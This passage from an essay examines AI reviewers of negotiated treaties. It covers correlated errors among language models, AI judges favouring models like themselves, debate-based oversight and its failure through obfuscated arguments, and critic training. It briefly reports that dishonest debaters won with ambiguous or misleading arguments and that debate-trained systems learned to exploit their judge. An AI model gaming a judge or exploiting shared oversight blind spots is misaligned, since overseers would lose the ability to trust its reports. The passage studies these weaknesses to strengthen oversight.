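The formula gives the same 9% for two reviewers: 0.18² is 0.0324, the variance of *d* is 0.0576, and they add up to 0.09.

The second reviewer does badly because the concessions that the first one misses tend to be harder to catch. Hard concessions make up only a tenth of the total but half of those that get past the first reviewer. The second reviewer misses half of the concessions that remain. Of the concessions that get past both, 90% are hard, and a third reviewer finds fewer than one in five of them. The principal would need 27 reviewers of this kind to reach the miss rate that the product rule predicts for three.

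Even if the principal verifies that these reviewers never exchange messages, it could still be wrong to multiply their miss rates. Littlewood and colleagues argue that the degree of dependence between software versions has to be measured rather than assumed.

### Reviewers with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee's result depends on drawing both reviewers from the same pool, so that what is hard for one is on average hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that condition. They asked what happens when developers produce the versions by deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other:

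chance that both miss = (average of *d* for A) × (average of *d* for B) + covariance of the two

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Two methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, when each tends to succeed on the cases where the other tends to fail.

In the example with hard and easy concessions, suppose that reviewers A and B each still miss 18%, but the 10% of concessions that are hard for each reviewer are all easy for the other. Together they miss 2.6%, which is better than the product rule's 3.2%. If half of A's hard cases are also hard for B, they miss 5.8%. If all of them are, the figure returns to 9%. The benefit of a second provider therefore depends on how much the two sets of hard cases overlap, which the principal cannot tell from the brand name alone.

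Littlewood and colleagues also find that variety helps when one success among several versions is enough, provided the methods are otherwise equally good. This applies when a single reviewer's finding is enough to alert the principal. With three methods and five versions, for example, a two-two-one split is better than three-one-one. The rule does not hold for majority votes, where a varied group of three can do worse than three versions built by the same method. A second method with very different weaknesses can still be a worse addition if it fails too often overall.

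Negative covariance is possible in practice, but the evidence for it is slim. Littlewood and Miller found it in data from one experiment with planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They found positive covariance in Knight and Leveson's data. The best example in AI auditing is Dong's pairing of an ordinary rule-checking program with an AI auditor, whose errors were nearly unrelated, judging by the counts. It is less clear that two large language models count as different methods in this sense. Their providers have separate staff and computers, but Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately, and their data still showed positive covariance.

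Separation can also make some errors harder to catch. Airbus used separately developed software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, and this communication helps to catch errors in the requirements. A principal who keeps reviewers strictly apart from everyone who knows the deal may similarly lose a chance to learn of a gap in the brief.

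### How often language models err together

N-version programming was expensive, so people used it mostly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper, and that people have started experimenting with them again. Extra reviews of a treaty would also be cheap relative to the treaty's value. A principal could probably afford a large panel, so the main question is whether the available models differ enough to justify one.

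*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether different models make the same mistakes. The study used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

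On Helm, the average pair agreed on 60% of these questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average pair agreed on 42%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. All of the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the Helm pairs agreed more often than expected by chance.

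Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the regression accounted for company. On Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would be expected to agree on about 74% of their joint errors, while sharing a company adds only about two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company and sharing an architecture each add somewhat more agreement than that much extra accuracy does. Both datasets suggest that a principal who hires the best model from each of several companies is choosing models that tend to agree when they are wrong.

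The chance level in these comparisons favors the critics, because question writers often include a tempting wrong answer that two quite different models could both choose. Agreement above a third therefore does not by itself show that the models reason alike. But the counterparty's wording in a treaty may be tempting in the same way, and it would not help the principal much to know that the reviewers had been misled for different reasons.

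Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. The measure subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

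similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With hard and easy concessions, two reviewers are both right 73% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. Two unrelated reviewers with the same accuracy would agree 70.5% of the time. The reviewers therefore agree 11.5 points more than chance, out of a possible 29.5. This gives a similarity of 0.39, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

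Goel and colleagues refined the measure for multiple-choice tests by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every option. A model split 51 to 49 between two options therefore counts as close to one split 49 to 51, even though their top answers differ.

Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether AI judges favour models like themselves. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. Some of the judges' preference for similar models is legitimate, because models that resemble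 a good judge also tend to be good. But after they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen without anything like loyalty. A judge with no answer key compares an answer with the one it would give itself, so if both models make the same mistake, the judge marks the answer as correct. Leaving the delegate's own model off the panel therefore deals with the crudest form of favouritism but does not go far enough. A model from another company that resembles the delegate may accept the counterparty's definition of suffering for the same reason the delegate did.

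Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, beyond the similarity that accuracy alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. A principal who chooses the most accurate reviewers may therefore get the ones whose misses overlap the most.

### How many independent reviewers a panel contains

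An *effective number of reviewers* is how many fully independent reviewers would carry the same information as the actual panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli calculates it with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the size of the panel and *r* is the average *error correlation* between pairs of its members, which is the degree to which two systems err on the same cases. The panel is equivalent to *k* independent reviewers if *r* is 0, and to only one if *r* is 1. As *k* grows, the effective number of reviewers approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it, so a panel with an error correlation of 0.5 is never equivalent to more than two independent reviewers.

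Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On the main test, each judge labelled pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Treaty reviewers do something similar when they check whether a clause guarantees what the brief demands. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the correct answer.

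The average error correlation was 0.391, so the effective number was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The example with hard and easy concessions happens to have nearly the same correlation, so its table gives a fair idea of how such errors can add up.

To see how much the correlation reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, and compared their majority vote with that of the real judges. The table shows the results for the main test and three others, each with 1,000 items.

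| Task | Effective number | Real majority vote | Best single judge | Independent majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the sentence follow? (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Does the sentence follow? (second collection) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits? | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two AI answers is better? | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

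On the main test, the panel's accuracy was 22 percentage points below what independent voting would have achieved, and no better than that of its best member. On the other three tests, the panel did worse than its best member. A principal could not simply have used the best member alone, because identifying it requires knowing the right answers. Five judges provided 90% of the independence that nine did. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points.

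Changing the procedure did not help much. The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or added randomness to the answers. It fell to 1.94 when the judges reasoned step by step. Other ways of combining votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, except for one unstable method that recovered more on one test but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

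In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Judges with independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on about 290 of them, so on about 29 they all gave the same wrong label, with no disagreement to signal the error. On the other 22 or so, they were all wrong but disagreed with each other, so someone who checked every disagreement would at least have looked at those items. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent.

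In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a case's difficulty is the share of *reviewers* who fail on it, regardless of how hard people find it. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, and found that it accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall on the main test, or 13.5% with a finer division. This result is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's explanation if some items are hard for language models in general but fairly easy for people. Kohli's estimate for human panels suggests something similar, since ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the three tests with human labels. The estimate probably understates how alike individual people are, because it draws labels from the pooled answers and does not follow particular people across items. Still, it gives a principal some reason to include a human reader on the panel if time allows.

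### Where the resemblance may come from

The most obvious explanation is a shared provider, since models from one company have data, methods and often an earlier model in common. This explains part of the correlation but apparently not most of it. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93.

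Shared training data could explain why using models from different companies makes so little difference. Providers all draw on the public internet, and if it contains far more treaties with loosely defined terms than analyses of how such definitions were exploited, every model will have learned from the same imbalance. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the three studies trained models on different data and compared their errors. The correlation that remains after accounting for company and architecture could have other causes.

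Models may also resemble each other because developers train them on each other's outputs, which would pass on mistakes along with knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They know of no publicly stated link between the two. Training one model on the other's outputs would explain this, but so would an undisclosed common base model. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer partly to avoid this effect. That does not rule out training on another company's outputs, so how much such training contributes to the overall resemblance between models is unknown.

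There is slightly more evidence about the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Goel and colleagues found that the link between ability and similarity was stronger among instruction-trained models, but they compared existing models, which also differ in many other ways. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single model's outputs became less varied after training on human feedback. If all providers reward confident, agreeable answers, their models could all become less likely to question a definition that looks reasonable. Goel and colleagues also report that an unusual internal design, called Mamba, may not be enough to make a model's errors different.

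Finally, shared errors may survive as systems improve. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing tends to remove the faults peculiar to one program, while faults that reflect common misunderstandings remain. AI developers also test their models heavily and fix the errors they find. The remaining errors may be mostly ones that nobody knows how to fix, which would help explain why the best models are the most alike. However, Goel and colleagues found that similarity increases only slightly on harder questions, so strong models cannot be alike simply because they have only hard questions left to get wrong.

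Whatever its cause, a shared blind spot could affect more than one deal. A reader of Forethought's coordination sketches warned that if all negotiation tools rely on one class of models, they will fail in the same ways. If Claude handles a certain type of conflict badly or favours certain positions, for example, every negotiation system built on Claude will do the same by default. In the star-systems case, the delegate, the mediator and the reviewer might all accept that suffering is whatever a mind reports, and so might the later AI model that Forethought would trust to void an ill-conceived deal. Many other communities could then sign treaties with the same loophole, and a counterparty could look for wording that gets past all of these systems.

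A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues gives some idea of the scale. Each firm ranked the same applicants with a language model chosen at random and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is error, but an applicant whom one model undervalued could not count on the other 19 firms to notice.

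### Whether these tests apply to a treaty

Someone who favours mixed panels can reply that almost all of this evidence comes from tests where a model chooses from a fixed set of answers, whereas a reviewer searching a treaty has to notice problems. Kim and colleagues' headline figure is especially hard to apply because it measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. A principal needs to know how often the second reviewer misses a concession that the first one missed. Two models that rarely get the same question wrong could still choose the same wrong answer whenever they do.

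This objection has less force against Kohli's results, because Kohli's correlation counts any wrong answer as an error and measures whether errors fall on the same items. That is close to measuring whether two reviewers miss the same clause. In Song's experiment, where models searched for planted errors, the counts for Opus and GPT-5.4 imply an error correlation of about 0.31, which makes the two reviewers worth about one and a half independent ones. This correlation is slightly below the average in Kohli's panel, but it comes from one run on 150 errors, so the true figure could easily be higher or lower. Models also don't seem to become very different when they can write freely. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which language models' responses resembled each other much more than people's responses did.

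A test can also record a shared error when its answer key is wrong and all the good models give the right answer. This could even produce the finding that better models are more alike. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key are wrong. Those questions would make up 30% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 90%, but at most 7.5% of those of a model that scores 60%. Kohli's main test has a milder version of the problem, because it deliberately includes many items on which people disagree. At least 80% of the labellers chose the same answer on only 179 of the 1,000 items.

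Kohli's data partly resolve this doubt. On those 179 items the effective number was 2.67, somewhat higher than for the whole test but still far from nine. The test that compares AI answers, which does not depend on a vote among labellers, gave the lowest effective number in the table. Disputed labels therefore probably exaggerate the correlation, but they do not seem to account for most of it. Their effect on the link with ability in the two 2025 studies is harder to judge.

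A better defence of panels is that most of the evidence against them concerns majority votes, whereas a principal who reads every finding needs only one reviewer to notice the problem. In Kohli's main test, the best single judge was wrong on 282 of the 1,000 items, while all nine were wrong on 51. At least one of the other eight judges was therefore right on more than four-fifths of the items the best judge got wrong, even though the panel had an effective number of only 2.18. However, the judges disagreed on 681 items, and someone would have to settle each of those. The figure of 51 also makes panels look more useful for reviewing deals than they are, because a judge choosing among only three labels can be right by luck, which is very unlikely for a reviewer looking for a loophole in a long treaty.

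These measurements will also become outdated. Kohli calls the results a snapshot, and the 2025 studies tested even older models. If errors keep converging as models improve, current systems would be more alike than the ones tested, but developers could also start training reviewers for variety. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise the effective number of independent judges on a nine-judge panel from 2.2 to 3.5.

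The principal can measure how much the reviewers on a particular panel share blind spots by hiding known concessions in practice drafts and recording which reviewers miss which ones. The most useful second reviewer is the one that catches the most concessions the first missed, with an acceptable number of false alarms.

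## The case for a reviewer whose task is to object

The arguments for and against mixed panels are both about who built the reviewers. A third view is that the reviewer's task matters more. A system that only has to say whether a deal is acceptable can summarize the deal fluently and approve it. If the same system has to make the best case that the deal harms the principal, it must search the clauses for evidence of harm.

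The principal sets part of the reviewer's task by writing its instructions, and the developer sets another part in training by giving the system a numerical reward for the outputs the developer wants more of. A developer that rewards agreeable answers may produce a reviewer that approves too easily, whatever its instructions. The company selling the review may also have commercial reasons to prefer an approval. Someone who holds this view would examine these incentives before comparing brand names.

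### An objection, an answer and a ruling

In the star-systems case, the principal could instruct one reviewer, the *objector*, to argue from the text that the settlement harms the principal. The objector points out that, under the definition of suffering in clause 2, the ban in clause 9 doesn't cover minds built never to report suffering. The delegate answers that clause 31 lets inspectors examine any mind. The objector replies that clause 31 allows inspections only for breaches of clause 9, so the inspectors would have to use the same faulty definition.

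The two systems now disagree only about whether the definition in clause 2 governs inspections under clause 31. A judge, who may be a person or another AI system, can rule on that after reading three clauses.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei worked out the theory behind such exchanges in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. In their game, two systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

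"AI safety via debate" uses a choice of holiday as its example. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. After each statement, the judge might have felt sure and been wrong. The debate ends when one side has no further argument it expects to change the judge's mind.

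The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every statement that supports the lie, while the opponent needs to refute only one. For example, suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. Her count for either the lower or the upper half of the range must also be false. Bob says which, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge can test that number without counting the rest.

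Irving and colleagues compare debate to classes of problems in computer science. A judge working alone can settle only questions that are easy to decide. If a system supplies evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If an opponent can reply, the first system wins only if its evidence survives every possible reply. Each further turn extends the range of questions the judge can settle. With enough turns and perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes an extremely long time.

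Real systems do not play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues say the central claim needs testing in each setting. The judge must be able to decide the last small point correctly, but may cling to a prior belief instead. The judge must also accept that one refuted point can be enough, even when the other points sound convincing. Finally, the evidence must be genuine, which the judge in a treaty review can confirm by checking each quoted clause against the draft.

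Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, could see only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Without that commitment, it won 74.4% of the time. The result suggests asking the delegate to state what each important clause does before it sees the objections, so that it cannot change its interpretation to suit each one.

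In the original game, Irving and colleagues let both players argue for the same answer, so neither has to lie. But a permanent objector must attack every draft, so it has to argue falsely when the draft is sound. The principal can avoid this by allowing the objector to report that it found no serious objection, although the objector may then stop looking for problems too early.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

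*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests of the game with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response. Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and chose its meaning later, so the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which did not know how the argument had since developed. A principal could do this literally with an AI delegate, by asking a fresh copy what "suffering" covers before the objection comes up. Other debaters made only true statements that were misleading in combination, so the researchers let the opponent challenge the inference from the statements to the conclusion. Treaty reviewers need the same option, because a hidden concession can consist of several terms that are harmless separately.

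Barnes and Christiano did not find a remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. Mathematicians can prove that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

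The dishonest debaters did something similar with physics questions. They picked a supporting claim that sounded reasonable and had about a 50% chance of being true even if their answer was wrong, and repeated this many times. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is one in 1,024. The argument almost certainly contains a false step, but no particular step looks suspicious.

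A delegate could produce such an argument without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose it defends a treaty with 500 claims about the treaty's effects, one of which is false. The objector may be confident, from experience with other treaties, that the conclusion is wrong. But if it cannot locate the error, a judge who checks one claim at random has a one in 500 chance of finding it. An honest delegate's defence of a good treaty could look the same to the judge, because it could also contain 500 claims and face an objector who insists that something must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to be searched for a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it contains many flaws.

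### Winning without finding the flaw

The original theory also assumed that the honest side could carry out an exponentially long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption with new rules that require only a manageable amount of computation from the honest side. But under these rules, debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. For a treaty, that would mean documenting how every clause works in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

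*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, in which one system, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, states how likely each combination of true and false claims is, without having to find the false one. The prover then chooses one claim for closer examination and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a human judges the last one. The prover earns points when it correctly predicts the direction of an error or inconsistency in the estimator's probabilities.

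Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator assigns each claim a 90% probability of being true and is certain that exactly one is false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little, and the estimator can reject the conclusion without finding the flaw.

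The estimator can also defeat an honest prover's correct argument by assigning low probabilities to many of its steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for the honest prover only if its argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε*. A lower *ρ* means a more stable argument.

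For example, suppose a ban depends on three safeguards, each with a 1% chance of failing. If all three must work, the chance that the ban fails can be as high as 3%, so *ρ* is 3. If any two are enough, the chance is at most 1.5%, so *ρ* is 1.5. The honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With four levels, the score is 1/243 if all three safeguards must work and about 1/8 if any two are enough. The smaller the score, the more accurate the estimator has to be for the score to be informative.

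A delegate may lose even when every clause of its treaty works, if its only defense is to show that hundreds of clauses all work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method gives no way to tell such an argument from a dishonest one. The principal could respond by asking for a draft with overlapping safeguards, which would also be a better treaty.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper had an error, which the July 2026 version fixes by changing the definition of stability. The guarantee against dishonest provers is an average over many questions, so it does not certify any particular treaty. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims at each step.

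### What happens when a judge hears an objector

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two AI debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not read and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. A tool confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. In *consultancy*, where a single system argues for one answer and the judge questions it, AI judges scored 54% and human judges 78%. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone consultant was.

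Much of the benefit of debate may not carry over to treaties, because the judge of a treaty can read the whole text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and it beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge could see all the information, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone.

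Kenton and colleagues also let a consultant choose which answer to defend, much as a delegate defends a deal it has already accepted. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. A principal should therefore hear an objector before relying on a delegate's account of its own deal.

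The closest test of a single objector is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). A strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debate condition, a critic running on the same model also examined the solution and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

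| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | none (−0.2) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points, could be chance |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |

In the three pairings with a clear gain, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic in these pairings was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic was present and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to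 separate these explanations from general ability.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. If this holds for treaties, the principal may need only one written objection and a judge who checks it against the text. However, a disputed definition may need more argument than code or logic puzzles, which have answers that a program can verify.

It also matters whether the judge is a human or an AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. Each question had two possible answers, and by design about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while a single consultant did not help them. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2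 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. People gained more than the AI judges, but they were still wrong more than two times in five.

The claim that lies are harder to defend also holds less well when a judge knows little about the subject. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems tried to persuade people of true and false claims. Among people with low confidence in their initial answers, the systems were equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. False claims did worse only when people were already confident of the truth. These were conversations with one AI system rather than debates, but a principal reading an unfamiliar clause is likely to be unsure too.

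### Training a critic to find faults

Instructions alone may not make a good objector, but developers can also train one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written code and recorded each one. They tested each bug on an existing critic, aiming for bugs it would miss at least once in three attempts. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would earn high ratings.

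CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. By rough extrapolation, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in the model's initial training to get the same improvement on inserted bugs without critic training. A developer could train a treaty reviewer the same way, by paying lawyers to hide concessions in sound drafts.

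But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also included more false ones. When contractors edited the critic's output, they caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, because they often deleted its comments. This supports giving a person the final say over the list of objections.

Newer work shows the same tendency. *VeriPhy* (2026) used lessons drawn from earlier clips to teach a critic to find flaws in clips generated by AI models of the physical world. With the first eight lessons, the critic's claims per clip rose from 9.5 to 15.1, and it found at least 34 more of the 502 known flaws. With 33 lessons, it made 16.7 claims per clip but found no more flaws than with eight. In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), a critic examined the output of an AI agent that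 writes detectors for security vulnerabilities. When the critic said the detectors had missed something, it was right 61% of the time. It also marked some of their findings as false alarms, and 97 of the 665 findings that the agent removed as a result were real vulnerabilities. A delegate that answers objections could similarly persuade the judge to dismiss a real concession.

Developers could discourage invented faults by penalizing false alarms. If an objector earns one point for each confirmed concession and loses *c* points for each false alarm, it gains on average by raising any objection whose chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 20% for a penalty of a quarter of a point and 50% for a penalty of one point. The right penalty depends on how many false alarms the principal can check.

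This scoring works only if someone can reliably tell which objections are right. *ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a code critic trained using the results of running the programs. The number of remaining errors dropped in all seven categories, and the researchers saw no sign that the critic had learned to game its reward. But the method needs an executable test for each training problem, and there is no such test for whether a treaty prevents suffering. If a developer instead rewards whatever convinces a judge, the objector may learn to be convincing whether or not its objections are right. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training by debate improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They cite another in which systems trained by debate were less likely to game their rewards than systems given ordinary training with AI feedback.

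### Banks that assess a merger

Company boards have long bought second opinions on deals, sometimes from advisers with an interest in the outcome. In a *fairness opinion*, a bank or other adviser assesses whether the price of a merger is fair before the board approves it. The adviser may have helped arrange the merger, and part of its fee may be payable only if the deal closes. Fairness opinions became more common after a 1985 Delaware court ruling, which made directors more worried about liability for approving mergers without enough information. Some boards may therefore buy them mainly for legal protection.

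Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, studied mergers from 1994 to 2003, in which 80% of the companies being bought and 37% of the buyers obtained a fairness opinion. The opinions obtained by the companies being bought had no effect on the outcome of the deal. Buyers with an opinion paid a lower premium over the market price, and the premium was lower still when several advisers gave opinions. This mildly supports second opinions, although boards that ask several advisers may also bargain harder. However, buyers with an opinion had a 2.3% lower stock return around the announcement than buyers without one, perhaps because boards seek opinions on deals they already doubt. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, examined deals from 1996 to 2011 and found no harm to shareholders after accounting for which companies choose to seek an opinion.

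*The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, found that banks advising buyers valued the target company well above the offer price on average, which made the purchase look like a bargain. The size of this bias was unrelated to the bank's earlier relationships with either company or to whether its fee depended on completion, although one would expect advisers paid only on completion to be the most lenient. Banks advising sellers valued the targets correctly on average. If a wish to close the deal had driven all the valuations, the sellers' banks should have set them too low.

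### When the provider sells to both sides

These findings suggest that a flat fee alone would not make an AI reviewer impartial. A bank paid a flat fee may still hope to be hired for the client's next merger. An AI provider may similarly hope for more business from the delegate's operator, which would not welcome a reviewer that keeps rejecting its deals.

The provider may also sell to the counterparty. In the star-systems case, the counterparty wants to run enormous numbers of artificial minds, which could make it one of the provider's largest customers. The principal can get a lenient review without anyone at the provider ordering one. If large customers complain about objections to their contracts, the provider may train its system to raise fewer of them. Hiring several providers does not solve this if the counterparty is an important customer of all of them.

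The principal itself should choose and pay the reviewer, ask about the provider's business with the counterparty, and keep the fee the same whether or not the deal closes. It can also test for favouritism by submitting the same practice draft twice with the parties' names swapped. If the reviewer objects to a clause only when it benefits an unknown company, it is judging the company rather than the clause. This test would not reveal a reviewer that is equally lenient with everyone, but planted concessions could.

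### Objections that no system thinks of

The most serious objection to this view is that an objector cannot point out a flaw that none of the systems can detect. Debate can show the judge what another participant knows. But if the objector, the delegate and the judge share a blind spot about the definition of suffering, they can argue at length without mentioning minds that don't report anything.

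The results from Elasky and colleagues fit this concern, since the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising errors. A critic may also miss more errors as the systems it checks become more capable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, cites a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Prover-estimator debate helps only partly, because the estimator can reject an argument without locating the flaw but must still have some reason to doubt it.

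In the earlier example, one reviewer missed 18% of all concessions, and half of those it missed were hard and half were easy. If being assigned to object led it to find every easy concession but no more of the hard ones, it would still miss 9% of all concessions.

The task of objecting may also uncover some of the concessions that are hard to spot. A system can know that some minds cannot report pain and still not think of them when summarising a treaty. Asking it to design a mind that suffers without breaking the ban could prompt it to use that knowledge. But if systems from different companies make overlapping errors, as they did in Kohli's panel, some concessions will probably escape every AI objector. For the star-systems treaty, it might be worth also asking a doctor who treats patients who cannot speak.

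## Whether AI reviewers can find concessions hidden in a draft

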